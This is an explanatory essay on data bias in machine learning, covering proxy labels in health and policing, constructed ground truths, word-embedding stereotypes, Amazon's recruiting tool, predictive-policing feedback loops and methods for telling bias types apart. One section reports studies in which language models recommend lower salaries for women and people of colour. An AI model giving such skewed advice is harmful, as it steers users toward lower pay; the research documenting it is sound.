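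A developer may not need much data to spot such a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which identified the least biased of these three labels using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. But AEquity can only choose among labels that someone has already collected.

The error was in the label, because the hospital wanted to know about health need and spending understated the need of Black patients. This is true even though insurers recorded the spending correctly and social inequality made it lower, which one could argue makes this a case of contextual bias.

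### Diagnoses as a measure of disease

Counting chronic conditions is a better way to measure health than counting dollars spent on care, but it has a similar weakness, because a patient with an undiagnosed illness will appear healthy. Hospital records alone are not enough to determine how often this happens, since doctors mainly test people they already suspect are ill.

UK Biobank, a large British research project, offers a way round this problem. It took blood from participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not they had symptoms. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared those blood tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. When a result indicated diabetes, chronic kidney disease or anaemia, they checked whether the person had any diagnosis or relevant treatment on record.

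They then trained pairs of models with identical inputs. One model in each pair learned from recorded diagnoses and the other from the blood tests. The researchers used each model to choose which tenth of the people without a recorded diagnosis should be tested, then counted how many of those chosen had disease-range values. The last row of the table compares the two models trained with a method called gradient boosting.

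| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with disease-range values | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Share of them with no record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of the unrecorded who gained a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found when the model learned from diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, had similar shortfalls for diabetes and anaemia. It initially had no shortfall for kidney disease, probably because there were too few cases to train the blood-test model well with hundreds of sparse inputs. Without those inputs, the model trained on diagnoses found 17% fewer cases than the one trained on blood tests.

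A missing record does not prove that a doctor missed a disease. The researchers had only one blood test per person at enrolment, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline result needs no diagnosis. Many values also returned to normal. Of 452 people with untreated, unrecorded anaemia-range values who gave blood again a few years later, only 26% were still in that range. But borderline cases do not explain the whole shortfall, because the model trained on diagnoses still found 48% fewer cases when the researchers counted only more severe anaemia.

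The differences between groups did not follow the pattern in the American study. Among people with anaemia-range values, 57% of non-white participants already had a record, compared with 36% of white participants, as did 45% of the most deprived fifth and 34% of the least deprived. Non-white and more deprived people without a record were also more likely to gain one in the next five years. Differences in severity did not explain this, and removing codes for inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease narrowed the five-year ethnic gap only from 14 percentage points to 11. For kidney disease, the only clear difference was that people tested in the previous year were more likely to gain a record. For diabetes, no simple comparison between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

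Jeong and colleagues cannot say why anaemia followed this pattern. One possible explanation is that people who see doctors more often have more chances to be diagnosed. Researchers cannot safely assume that records understate illness most among disadvantaged people. They need evidence about the particular condition and health system to determine the direction of the error.

Equal recording would not guarantee equal performance either. Diabetes records showed no clear ethnic gap, but the model trained on them found only 32% of the unrecorded cases among non-white participants, while the model trained on blood tests found 89%. The blood-test model did so by selecting 74% of non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the records model. About 3% of those selected by each model had disease-range values.

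The study also shows that biased labels can make a test misleading. One of the anaemia models learned to predict who would be diagnosed in the next five years. The gradient-boosting models differed only in their labels, and among them this one was the best when judged against later diagnoses but the worst when judged against the blood tests. A hospital with only diagnoses to test against would have picked the model that was worst at finding anaemia.

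### Instruments

Blood tests can also be biased. The diabetes test measures HbA1c, a form of haemoglobin that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that South Asian and Black people may have higher HbA1c than white people with the same blood sugar. Some of the extra cases that their second model found could therefore be a product of the test.

The pulse oximeter, a better-known example, clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the red and infrared light that passes through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high on darker skin. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with direct measurements of their arterial blood oxygen. Among patients whose oximeter showed an apparently acceptable 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients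 and 3.6% of the white patients. A model that uses these readings to decide who needs oxygen will underestimate the need of Black patients, even if nurses copy every number correctly. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test the devices on more people, with a wider range of skin tones.

### Arrests as a measure of offending

Doctors can check an oximeter's readings against arterial blood, but nobody has an equivalent way to check measurements of crime. COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", according to Jacobs and Wallach. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong.

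Suppose that 20% of the people released from prison in each of two districts commit another crime. Police in the first district arrest half of those who do, and police in the second arrest a quarter. Arrest data will then show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%. A model that predicts arrest perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as dangerous, and it will appear accurate when checked against new arrests. If police then send more patrols to the first district, the gap may grow.

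Whether real arrest data are biased in this way, and in which direction, depends on the offence and the place. Coston cites research by Fogliato and colleagues, who question arrest as a proxy for offending because its validity may differ by race. The dispute over COMPAS's error rates does not settle the matter, because both sides used re-arrest to measure reoffending.

### Is every ground truth constructed?

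Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that the problem extends beyond poor proxies, because the labels developers treat as correct always result from human choices, and other choices would have produced a different "truth".

The way things are measured can bias data even when the subject has no obvious social content. Scientists cataloguing fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had an earlier picture of the site without it and a later one with it. Some new craters must have failed this test because no spacecraft had photographed the site in time. In another project, a model sorted the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged the types into five, accuracy rose to 92%. Neither set of labels is inherently right, so someone choosing a landing site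 has to decide which distinctions matter and how much error is tolerable.

Labelling choices can also become invisible to later users. A popular mushroom dataset takes its labels from a field guide and puts species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This is a sensible precaution when deciding what to eat, but the dataset does not record which species were uncertain, so users cannot separate them from those known to be poisonous.

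Högberg and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that good datasets are the best available representation of natural facts. They answer that each step in making a dataset had alternatives, some of which may have been better. Another is that experts can act as oracles or neutral sensors. Studies of medical experts count against this, since specialists disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Crowds of paid labellers disagree too, and a majority vote hides the disagreement without showing who was right. A third reply is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. They accept that this might improve performance but say that it cannot remove the choices involved in making a dataset. They answer the objection that documenting all this is too much work by saying that the work is necessary for people to use the data properly.

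Högberg and colleagues are right that ground truths depend on choices. The Biobank researchers, for example, had to choose thresholds for anaemia, and they used 12 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre for women and 13 for men. The claim that ground truths are "therefore subjective" is less convincing. Once someone has fixed the threshold and the unit, a person's haemoglobin is above it or below it, and a laboratory can get the answer wrong. Some constructed labels are also better than others for a given purpose. The cost label in the American study was worse than the alternatives for finding sick patients. Högberg and colleagues do not claim that all constructed labels are equally good. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, which is close to what Obermeyer's team did.

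### How far better measurement can go

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable, and the 84% reduction in bias supports that conclusion. How much bias anyone can remove depends on whether a better measurement exists.

A better measurement often exists for a physical quantity such as blood oxygen or haemoglobin. Researchers can take it for some people, estimate the error in each group and correct it. Even a modest sample can help. When the Biobank researchers trained a logistic regression model on blood tests from a random tenth of the participants available for training, it found 66 anaemia cases per thousand people tested. The same kind of model found 57 when trained on everyone's diagnoses and 73 when trained on everyone's blood tests. The gain was small for diabetes, and there was none for kidney disease, which had far fewer cases to learn from.

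Offending, teaching ability and health need have no reference measurement to compare a proxy with. Researchers can replace a bad proxy with a better one, or check whether several imperfect proxies agree, but they cannot calculate how much bias remains. The manufacturer's figure of 84%, for example, is based on excess chronic conditions on record, so it leaves out any illness that doctors had failed to diagnose.

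The hospital wanted to give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most, and it assumed that these were the sickest. Even a perfect measure of illness would therefore be only a proxy for benefit. A randomised trial could test the hospital's assumption for groups of patients, but it could not measure the benefit to any one person, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme.

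## How can accurate data be biased by the society it describes?

Contextual bias can remain even when developers have sampled the right people and measured everything correctly, because the objectionable pattern is in *X* and *Y* themselves. A model that learns this data accurately can still do harm, and a more accurate model will only reproduce the pattern more exactly.

The harm can take two forms, a distinction Suresh and Guttag adopt from Solon Barocas and colleagues. *Allocative harm* means withholding an opportunity or resource from some people, as when a lender rejects more applicants from a district that past discrimination made poorer. *Representational harm* means stereotyping or stigmatising a group, as when a program refers to every nurse as "she" and every engineer as "he", even if nobody loses a job as a result. Allocative harm gets more attention, partly because it is easier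 to measure.

### Word embeddings

Models learn social patterns from text even when nobody intends them to. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often about 300, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. If writers use "she" near "nurse" more often than near "engineer", the numbers for "she" will be closer to those for "nurse" than to those for "engineer".

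Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, measured these patterns by adapting a psychological test. The Implicit Association Test times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words than when insects are. For embeddings, the researchers replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two words' lists, which is higher when the lists are more alike. The association of a word *w* with one set of words *A* (such as pleasant ones) over another set *B* (unpleasant ones) is

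*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average cosine between *w* and the words in *A* − average cosine between *w* and the words in *B*

The test averages this score over each of two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, and divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the scores for all the words. The largest possible result is 2.

In a word embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European-American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than African-American names were (1.41), and male names were more strongly associated with career words, as opposed to family words, than female names were (1.81). The directions of these associations are more trustworthy than their sizes. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites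 a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test used to measure them systematically overestimates bias.

Such associations can affect other programs. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple one that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. A review that mentions an actor with a European-American name would score higher than the same review with an African-American name.

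Some of the associations were also accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of US workers in that job who were women. The journal version of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) describes the biases it reports as morally neutral, problematic or "simply veridical" (accurate). These categories can overlap. Associating nursing with women is accurate, but a program that used the association to screen applicants for a nursing job would be unfair to men.

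Text does not record the world directly, however. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the gender associations of job titles in a word embedding with census figures and with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. Separately, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding and the census figures explained 41%. In a regression that included both, only the ratings remained significant. The embedding was therefore a better guide to what people think about jobs than to who does them. A developer can treat it as accurate for studying how people write, but using it to estimate the make-up of the workforce also creates a measurement problem.

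Garg and colleagues also examined embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century. Words for intelligence became more closely associated with women over time, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no significant change. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "cruel" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" by 1990.

### Advice from current language models

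Chatbots have largely replaced these older embeddings, and developers train them further to avoid offensive answers, but social patterns still appear in their advice. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked language models what salary a person should request, varying the person's description and repeating each case 30 times. The models suggested substantially less for women than for men, and less for people of colour and Hispanic people. They tended to suggest more for migrants described as expatriates and less for those described as refugees.

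*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) describes a larger test with 86,000 queries. In the first part, 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice differed only in the candidate's stated gender, age and occupation. The recommended salary averaged $2,408 higher for men. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and men received 61% of the mentions of stock options.

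The second part used 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. Each model recommended a salary and then ranked 25 employment terms by how important they were to negotiate. All four suggested higher pay for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. For women, the odds of a higher ranking were 2.32 times those for men on remote or hybrid work, 2.26 times on parental leave and 0.61 times on stock options. The prompts did not mention children or preferences.

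Born and colleagues also asked 500 US adults whether they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The models' rankings closely followed these stereotypes, with an absolute correlation of 0.71. Training text is a likely source, but the experiment did not test this, and the tenfold difference between models suggests that developers' choices matter too. The names were all stereotypically white, and two of the models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are smaller versions that their makers sell at lower prices.

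If employers pay women less, a lower salary figure for women might be a reasonable forecast of what employers will offer, but it is still poor advice on what to ask for. Nobody has yet shown how much such advice changes people's pay. Born and colleagues say that finding out would require following real users over time.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

A hiring tool that Amazon abandoned made contextual bias widely known. Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), is based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built programs to score applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the programs on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men.

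By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the system neutral to these terms, but it could still have discriminated in other ways. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

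Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The tool also had problems unrelated to gender, as it often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random.

The case looks like contextual bias, because the résumés reflected a male-dominated industry. But a shortage of women alone would not make a model mark women down. If a company had rated the same proportion of male and female applicants as suitable, knowing an applicant's sex would not help predict the rating. The model must have learned either from labels that favoured men or from a comparison with existing staff. Goodman favours the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, arguing that a search for résumés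 like those in the training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin does not say what the labels were. If they came from recruiters who had underrated women, the tool also had measurement bias.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Amazon's attempt to repair the tool illustrates the general problem that a model can penalize women without any record of applicants' sex. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women were rated suitable in the past data. The developers delete the column for sex. But "women's" appears on 100 of the women's résumés and none of the men's, and 40 of those 100 women were rated suitable, the same 40% as among women generally. Of the 900 résumés without the word, 460, or 51%, were rated suitable. A model trained on these ratings will learn to give lower scores to résumés that contain the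 word.

If the developers delete the word too, the names of colleges and sports teams may carry the same information. Researchers call this *redundant encoding*. Even weak clues can reveal a lot together. If each of 25 independent clues points to the correct sex 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 clues, this rises to about 98%. Real clues overlap, so each adds less, but Amazon's models recognised some 50,000 terms.

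The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race either. A company may even reconstruct a sensitive attribute on purpose. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts how Facebook used algorithms to assign users an "ethnic affinity", which advertisers could use to exclude people from their advertisements. Developers could try to delete every feature related to the attribute, but they would also lose useful information. For example, a lender that removed everything correlated with race might have to remove income.

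### Predictive policing

A model's decisions can also change the data it later learns from. Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this in *To predict and serve?*, using drug crime in Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police. The algorithm uses past police records to choose places for extra patrols the next day.

To estimate drug use without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population matching Oakland's. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When the researchers ran the algorithm on the police records, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. They then assumed that extra patrols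 would uncover 20% more crime in the targeted areas. When they added those crimes to the records, the algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated on the same areas.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens with a simple model. An urn contains balls for two areas, *A* and *B*. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball for the same area.

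Suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in *A* and 11% of the time in *B*. Starting with 50 balls for each area, the next ball added is 1.1 times as likely to be for *B*, which correctly reflects the difference in crime. But once the urn contains 60 balls for *B* and 40 for *A*, the next one is 1.65 times as likely to be for *B*, because the police now go there more often. If *n* is the number of balls for an area and *λ* is its crime rate, then

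chance that the next ball is for *B* ÷ chance that it is for *A* = (*n*_B × *λ*_B) ÷ (*n*_A × *λ*_A)

The records reflect both crime and police attention. Ensign and colleagues prove that area *B* will eventually receive all the patrols, although its fair share is 52.4%. If the two crime rates are equal, the final split of patrols depends on chance and the starting numbers, so the police never learn that the areas have the same crime rate.

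Ignoring chance fluctuations, an urn that starts with 50 balls for each area would need more than a trillion records before *B* received 90% of the patrols. The process is much faster if old records expire, because each new record then counts for more. PredPol's algorithm uses only recent records, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. In their simulation of Oakland's two areas with the most recorded incidents, one came to receive all the patrols within 1,000 days, although its estimated share of the crime was 56.7%.

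Residents also report crimes in places where no police are patrolling. If these reports carry half the weight in the data and match the true crime rates, *B*'s share in the example with rates of 10% and 11% settles at 53.6%, close to the correct share. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also doubt that reports match true rates, because people in some areas report crime more readily than people in others.

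PredPol objected to the Oakland study, saying that it avoided predicting drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because there was an independent survey to compare against, and that their argument applied to any unevenly recorded police data. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol, as The Markup (2021) reports. This is evidence that the software was no worse than existing practice, but existing practice may itself have been biased.

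The loop in these studies has social causes, but it is mainly measurement bias, because the police records do not match the crimes people commit. If each row of the dataset is a crime instead of a neighbourhood, one could call the missing rows collection bias. Ensign and colleagues can correct the bias in their model by giving less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled areas, much as survey researchers give less weight to people who were more likely to be selected. This works because the true crime rates have not changed.

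A contextual loop changes the facts that data records. If women follow a chatbot's advice to ask for less money, and employers then pay them less, next year's payroll records will accurately show a wider pay gap between men and women. Reweighting the records could not make them more accurate, because they already show what employers paid.

### Is accurate data really biased?

One could object that accurate data are not biased. A thermometer that correctly shows a fever is not biased against the patient. If payroll records show that women earn less, the fault lies with employers, or with a developer who uses the records to decide what women should earn, and falsifying the records would make the injustice harder to see.

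Garg and colleagues used embeddings to study the history of stereotypes, so the stereotypes were their evidence, and removing them would have ruined the data for that purpose. An employer who used the same embeddings to rank applicants would have good reason to object to the stereotypes. Since the embeddings are identical in both cases, whether they are biased depends partly on how they are used.

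Accurate data can still be biased because it can breach a moral standard instead of a factual one, such as the principle that equally qualified people should have equal chances. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for bias that does harm. They argue that prejudice can be identified only by its consequences, so no algorithm could remove it without knowledge of the society. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan recommends treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which ones are acceptable in a machine, instead of trying to "sanitize" them away.

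Calling payroll data "biased" may lead a developer to look for missing workers or faulty entries, find none and conclude that the problem is solved, while calling the data "accurate" may lead the developer to conclude that there was never a problem. Suresh and Guttag similarly worry that the phrase "data is biased" treats data as a fixed object, separate from the history and human choices that produced it.

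*Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera, 2020) suggests that regulation move away from the word "bias", because it implies that bias-free data are possible, and rely instead on established legal definitions of discrimination. One practical advantage is that a court can find that a hiring rule has an unlawful effect without deciding whether the data behind it were biased. But the word "bias" need not imply that bias-free data are possible. Someone can call payroll data biased by the standard of equal pay without supposing that any accurate record of the same workforce would meet that standard. Discrimination law is also better suited to allocative harm, such as an unfair rejection, than to stereotyping, such as a chatbot repeatedly making the nurses in its stories women.

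## How can one tell which kind of bias is at work?

Suppose a college wants to predict which applicants will become competent at a trade. Its records show that 40% of past trainees from group A became competent, but only 20% of those from group B. The figure for A is correct. The figure for B has at least three possible explanations.

The college's data could show that 20% of B's trainees became competent for any of three reasons. First, cases may be missing. Suppose 400 of B's 1,000 trainees became competent, but 250 of them took jobs in another city before the college gathered its data. It has records of the other 150 and of all 600 who did not become competent, so the rate in its data is 150 out of 750, or 20%. Second, the college may have everyone's records, but some labels may be wrong. If 400 trainees became competent and the assessors wrongly failed half of them, the data show 200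 out of 1,000. Third, the inequality may be real. If B's trainees had to work in the evenings and could practise less, perhaps only 200 out of 1,000 became competent, and the assessors marked everyone correctly.

A developer who believes that B's true rate is 40% might give extra weight to B's recorded successes until B's rate in the weighted data is 40%. The weight needed is 8/3 in every case, because the records always contain four failures for each success.

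| What happened in B | Recorded successes and failures | True rate | Rate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent trainees are missing | 150 and 600 | 40% | 40% |
| Assessors failed competent trainees | 200 and 800 | 40% | 40% |
| Conditions were unequal | 200 and 800 | 20% | 40% |

If cases are missing, the weighted data are right, provided the 150 resemble the 250 who left. If labels are wrong, the overall rate is now right, but 200 of B's 800 recorded failures are still competent people, and an employer who checks the records will turn them away. If the inequality is real, the correction replaces a true figure with a false one and hides the fact that the trainees need more time to practise.

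### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Let *p* be B's true rate, *β* the share of its successes that enter the dataset, and *ν* the share of those that the assessors record as failures. If all the true failures enter the dataset correctly, then

recorded rate = *pβ*(1 − *ν*) ÷ (*pβ* + 1 − *p*)

The college knows that the left side of the equation is 0.2, but the right side has three unknowns. Missing cases (*p* = 0.4, *β* = 0.375, *ν* = 0), wrong labels (0.4, 1, 0.5) and real inequality (0.2, 1, 0) all solve the equation. So do countless mixtures of these, such as a true rate of 30% with a third of the successes misrecorded.

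Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that weighting can lead a learning algorithm to the best rule whether successes are missing at random or labellers flip them at random. But they assume that groups A and B have the same true success rate, which rules out real inequality and lets them work out *β* or *ν* by comparing the groups. They caution that the form of the correction is "tied to the exact bias model".

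A recorded rate that matches the true rate doesn't guarantee good data either. In another of their examples, adapted here to 1,000 trainees, 250 are competent. The dataset omits two thirds of the 750 others, and the assessors fail half of the competent ones. That leaves 125 recorded successes among 500 people, or 25%, which is also the true rate. But half of the competent trainees have the wrong label, and weighting the data to match the true rate would change nothing.

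The group membership column may itself be wrong. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) points out that some people misreport their group because they fear discrimination. If 250 of B's 400 competent trainees had registered as members of A, the college would again see 150 successes among 750 members of B, even though nobody was missing and every assessment was right. If A were much larger than B, A's rate would barely change.

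More columns can provide clues. If many of B's recorded failures have the same attendance and test marks as A's successes, the college has reason to suspect the assessors. But B's trainees had to leave for their evening jobs, so the same attendance might have meant less practice for them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proves this point more generally by constructing two scenarios with different causes but identical joint distributions of outcomes, groups and scores, so any test that uses only those quantities must give the same result for both. Adding the features helps little without some assumption about what they mean.

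Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, compare two kinds of medical data that link a sensitive attribute to a disease: brain scans in which older patients more often have Alzheimer's disease, and skin images in which a disease appears more common in one racial group because access to dermatology clinics is unequal. A model should use the link with age, which is a real risk factor, but should not learn the link that unequal access created. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that measurement bias and historical bias can look much the same statistically, and that interpreting them depends on prior assumptions. This is a good reason to classify bias as Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026) do in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, where it is an "error indicator", a pattern that hints at errors but needs judgement, and not an error in itself.

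### What outside evidence can separate

The college could retest everyone in its dataset. If the labels are wrong, 200 of B's 800 recorded failures will pass. If the retest confirms the records, the college still won't know whether competent trainees are missing from the dataset or the inequality is real. The UK Biobank blood tests have the same limit, because they can reveal undiagnosed illness among participants but not among people who never joined.

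A survey of all B's former trainees, including those who left, would estimate the true rate. A random sample of 100 would usually be enough to tell 20% from 40%, since the result would normally fall between 12% and 28% if the true rate were 20%, and between 30% and 50% if it were 40%. Telling 20% from 22% would take thousands of people. A result near 40% would rule out real inequality as the explanation, but would not show whether the cause was missing cases or wrong labels. The survey could repeat the original fault if the trainees who moved away don't reply, and asking people to rate their own competence could introduce a new measurement error.

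Linking a dataset to other records can show who is missing from it. An enrolment register with 1,000 names from B would show that the dataset lacks 250 of them. The true rate could be anything from 15%, if none of the 250 became competent, to 40%, if all of them did. Employers' records might narrow that range. But a second record is useful only if its errors are independent of those in the first. Conviction records, for example, depend on the same policing as arrest records, so they also miss offences that police never noticed.

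To audit the recording process, the college could have assessors mark identical work under names that suggest different groups. This would show whether they treat the groups differently, but not how many labels in the existing dataset are wrong. To estimate that number, a panel would have to re-mark a random sample of old work without knowing who did it. Neither audit can detect trainees missing from the dataset. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to audits of human labels. With it, an auditor can check whether assessors cannot tell good work from bad in one group, or can tell but set a higher bar for that group. The method needs trustworthy answers for at least some cases. The same paper notes that researchers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it.

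Sometimes other researchers have already compared a label with what it is meant to measure. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) cites studies in which Black and Latinx children were more likely than white children to be suspended or expelled for similar behaviour. Suspensions would therefore be a biased label for bad behaviour. A developer could not detect this from a table of suspensions alone, because the table does not record how the children behaved.

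Someone who knows the institution and how its data were labelled can anticipate where bias may arise. Jones and colleagues imagine a set of chest X-rays whose labels a language model extracted from radiologists' reports. If the model reads English better than Spanish, label quality will vary between hospitals. Where such a fault is likely, the researchers suggest relabelling the data under one consistent policy.

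People who know an institution well can often tell which way its data is biased, but not by how much. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write their assumptions about bias as explicit rules, for example that a lender wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods. The 10% has to come from knowledge of the field or from a subset of cases that have both the biased label and a correct one. If the program instead estimates the error rates while it trains the model, several solutions fit the data equally well, and some may be biased.

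To establish contextual bias, the college would need to know why B's true rate is lower and judge whether that reason is objectionable. Even a perfect survey showing that the rate is 20% would not be enough. The reason might be objectionable if trainees needed evening jobs to pay the rent, but it might not be if they preferred another trade.

### Which faults do the most damage?

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and four colleagues altered seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some or all of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered data.

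Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with a favourable label whom the model correctly identifies, and the gap is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The table gives the average gap in percentage points over ten runs, using logistic regression for tabular data and neural networks for images. The second column shows how well a classifier could predict group membership from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

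| Dataset and group | Predictability of group | Original gap | Group removed | A fifth of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
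| Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group changed no gap by more than three points. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, and narrowed it in the marital status comparison. Wrong labels did much more harm. Flipping a fifth of the favourable labels significantly widened four gaps, and flipping all of them widened six. The two exceptions were the datasets in which group membership was hardest to predict.

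Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain why proxies matter. For a person with features *x*, a model's prediction is in effect a weighted average of the predictions for each group *a*:

chance of *y* given *x* = Σ (chance of *y* given *x* and *a*) × (chance of *a* given *x*)

If the features reveal which group a person belongs to, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, and wrong labels in group B distort the rule for B. Otherwise, the model learns one rule from both groups, and correct labels from group A can compensate for a modest number of wrong ones in B. When Jones and Glocker mislabelled a quarter of one group's positive cases in medical images, accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the five comparisons where the group's predictability was below 0.9. As predictability rose, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group.

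Weak proxies can also spread the harm to other groups. In the reoffending data, the gap was about the same after all the flips as before, but only because the model had become nearly useless for both groups. Among people who did not reoffend, the share it correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% for African-American defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mammograms. Wrong labels in a group the model could not distinguish changed how it represented images from every group, while wrong labels on images from one recognisable make of scanner mainly affected images from that make.

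Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised underrepresentation in training data, though they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Their conclusion is sound for the underrepresentation they tested, which removed people regardless of outcome and so did not lower the group's recorded success rate. The college's data are different because only successful trainees are missing. Blum and Stangl show how serious this can be. Suppose the best possible rule would accept 900 applicants from B, of whom 600 would succeed. If the training data include only a third of those 600 but all 300 who would fail, the rule with the fewest errors will reject all such applicants, because the data show 200 successes and 300 failures.

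The experiments also depended on a rule learned from one group working reasonably well for the other, which is not always true, as face analysis shows. There is weaker evidence that leaving a group out altogether can be better than including it with a fifth of its favourable labels flipped. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status.

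The test sets were "unbiased" only in the sense that they were random samples of the original data, whose labels Ceccon and colleagues took as correct. The reoffending labels, for example, may already have had the faults of arrest data. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the bias that the researchers added, not how much bias the data already contained.

### Clues inside the data

A developer usually has only the original data, without a clean copy for comparison. Ceccon and colleagues propose a *Data Bias Profile*, a set of three measures that need no outside information to calculate. One is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's share. Another is how well the other features predict group membership, as in the table above. The third, *separation difference*, is meant to detect wrong labels. It uses a model's scores to compare how easily successes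 and failures can be told apart:

separation difference = ½ × [(chance that a success in A outranks a failure in B − chance that a success in B outranks a failure in A) + (chance that a success in A outranks a failure in A − chance that a success in B outranks a failure in B)]

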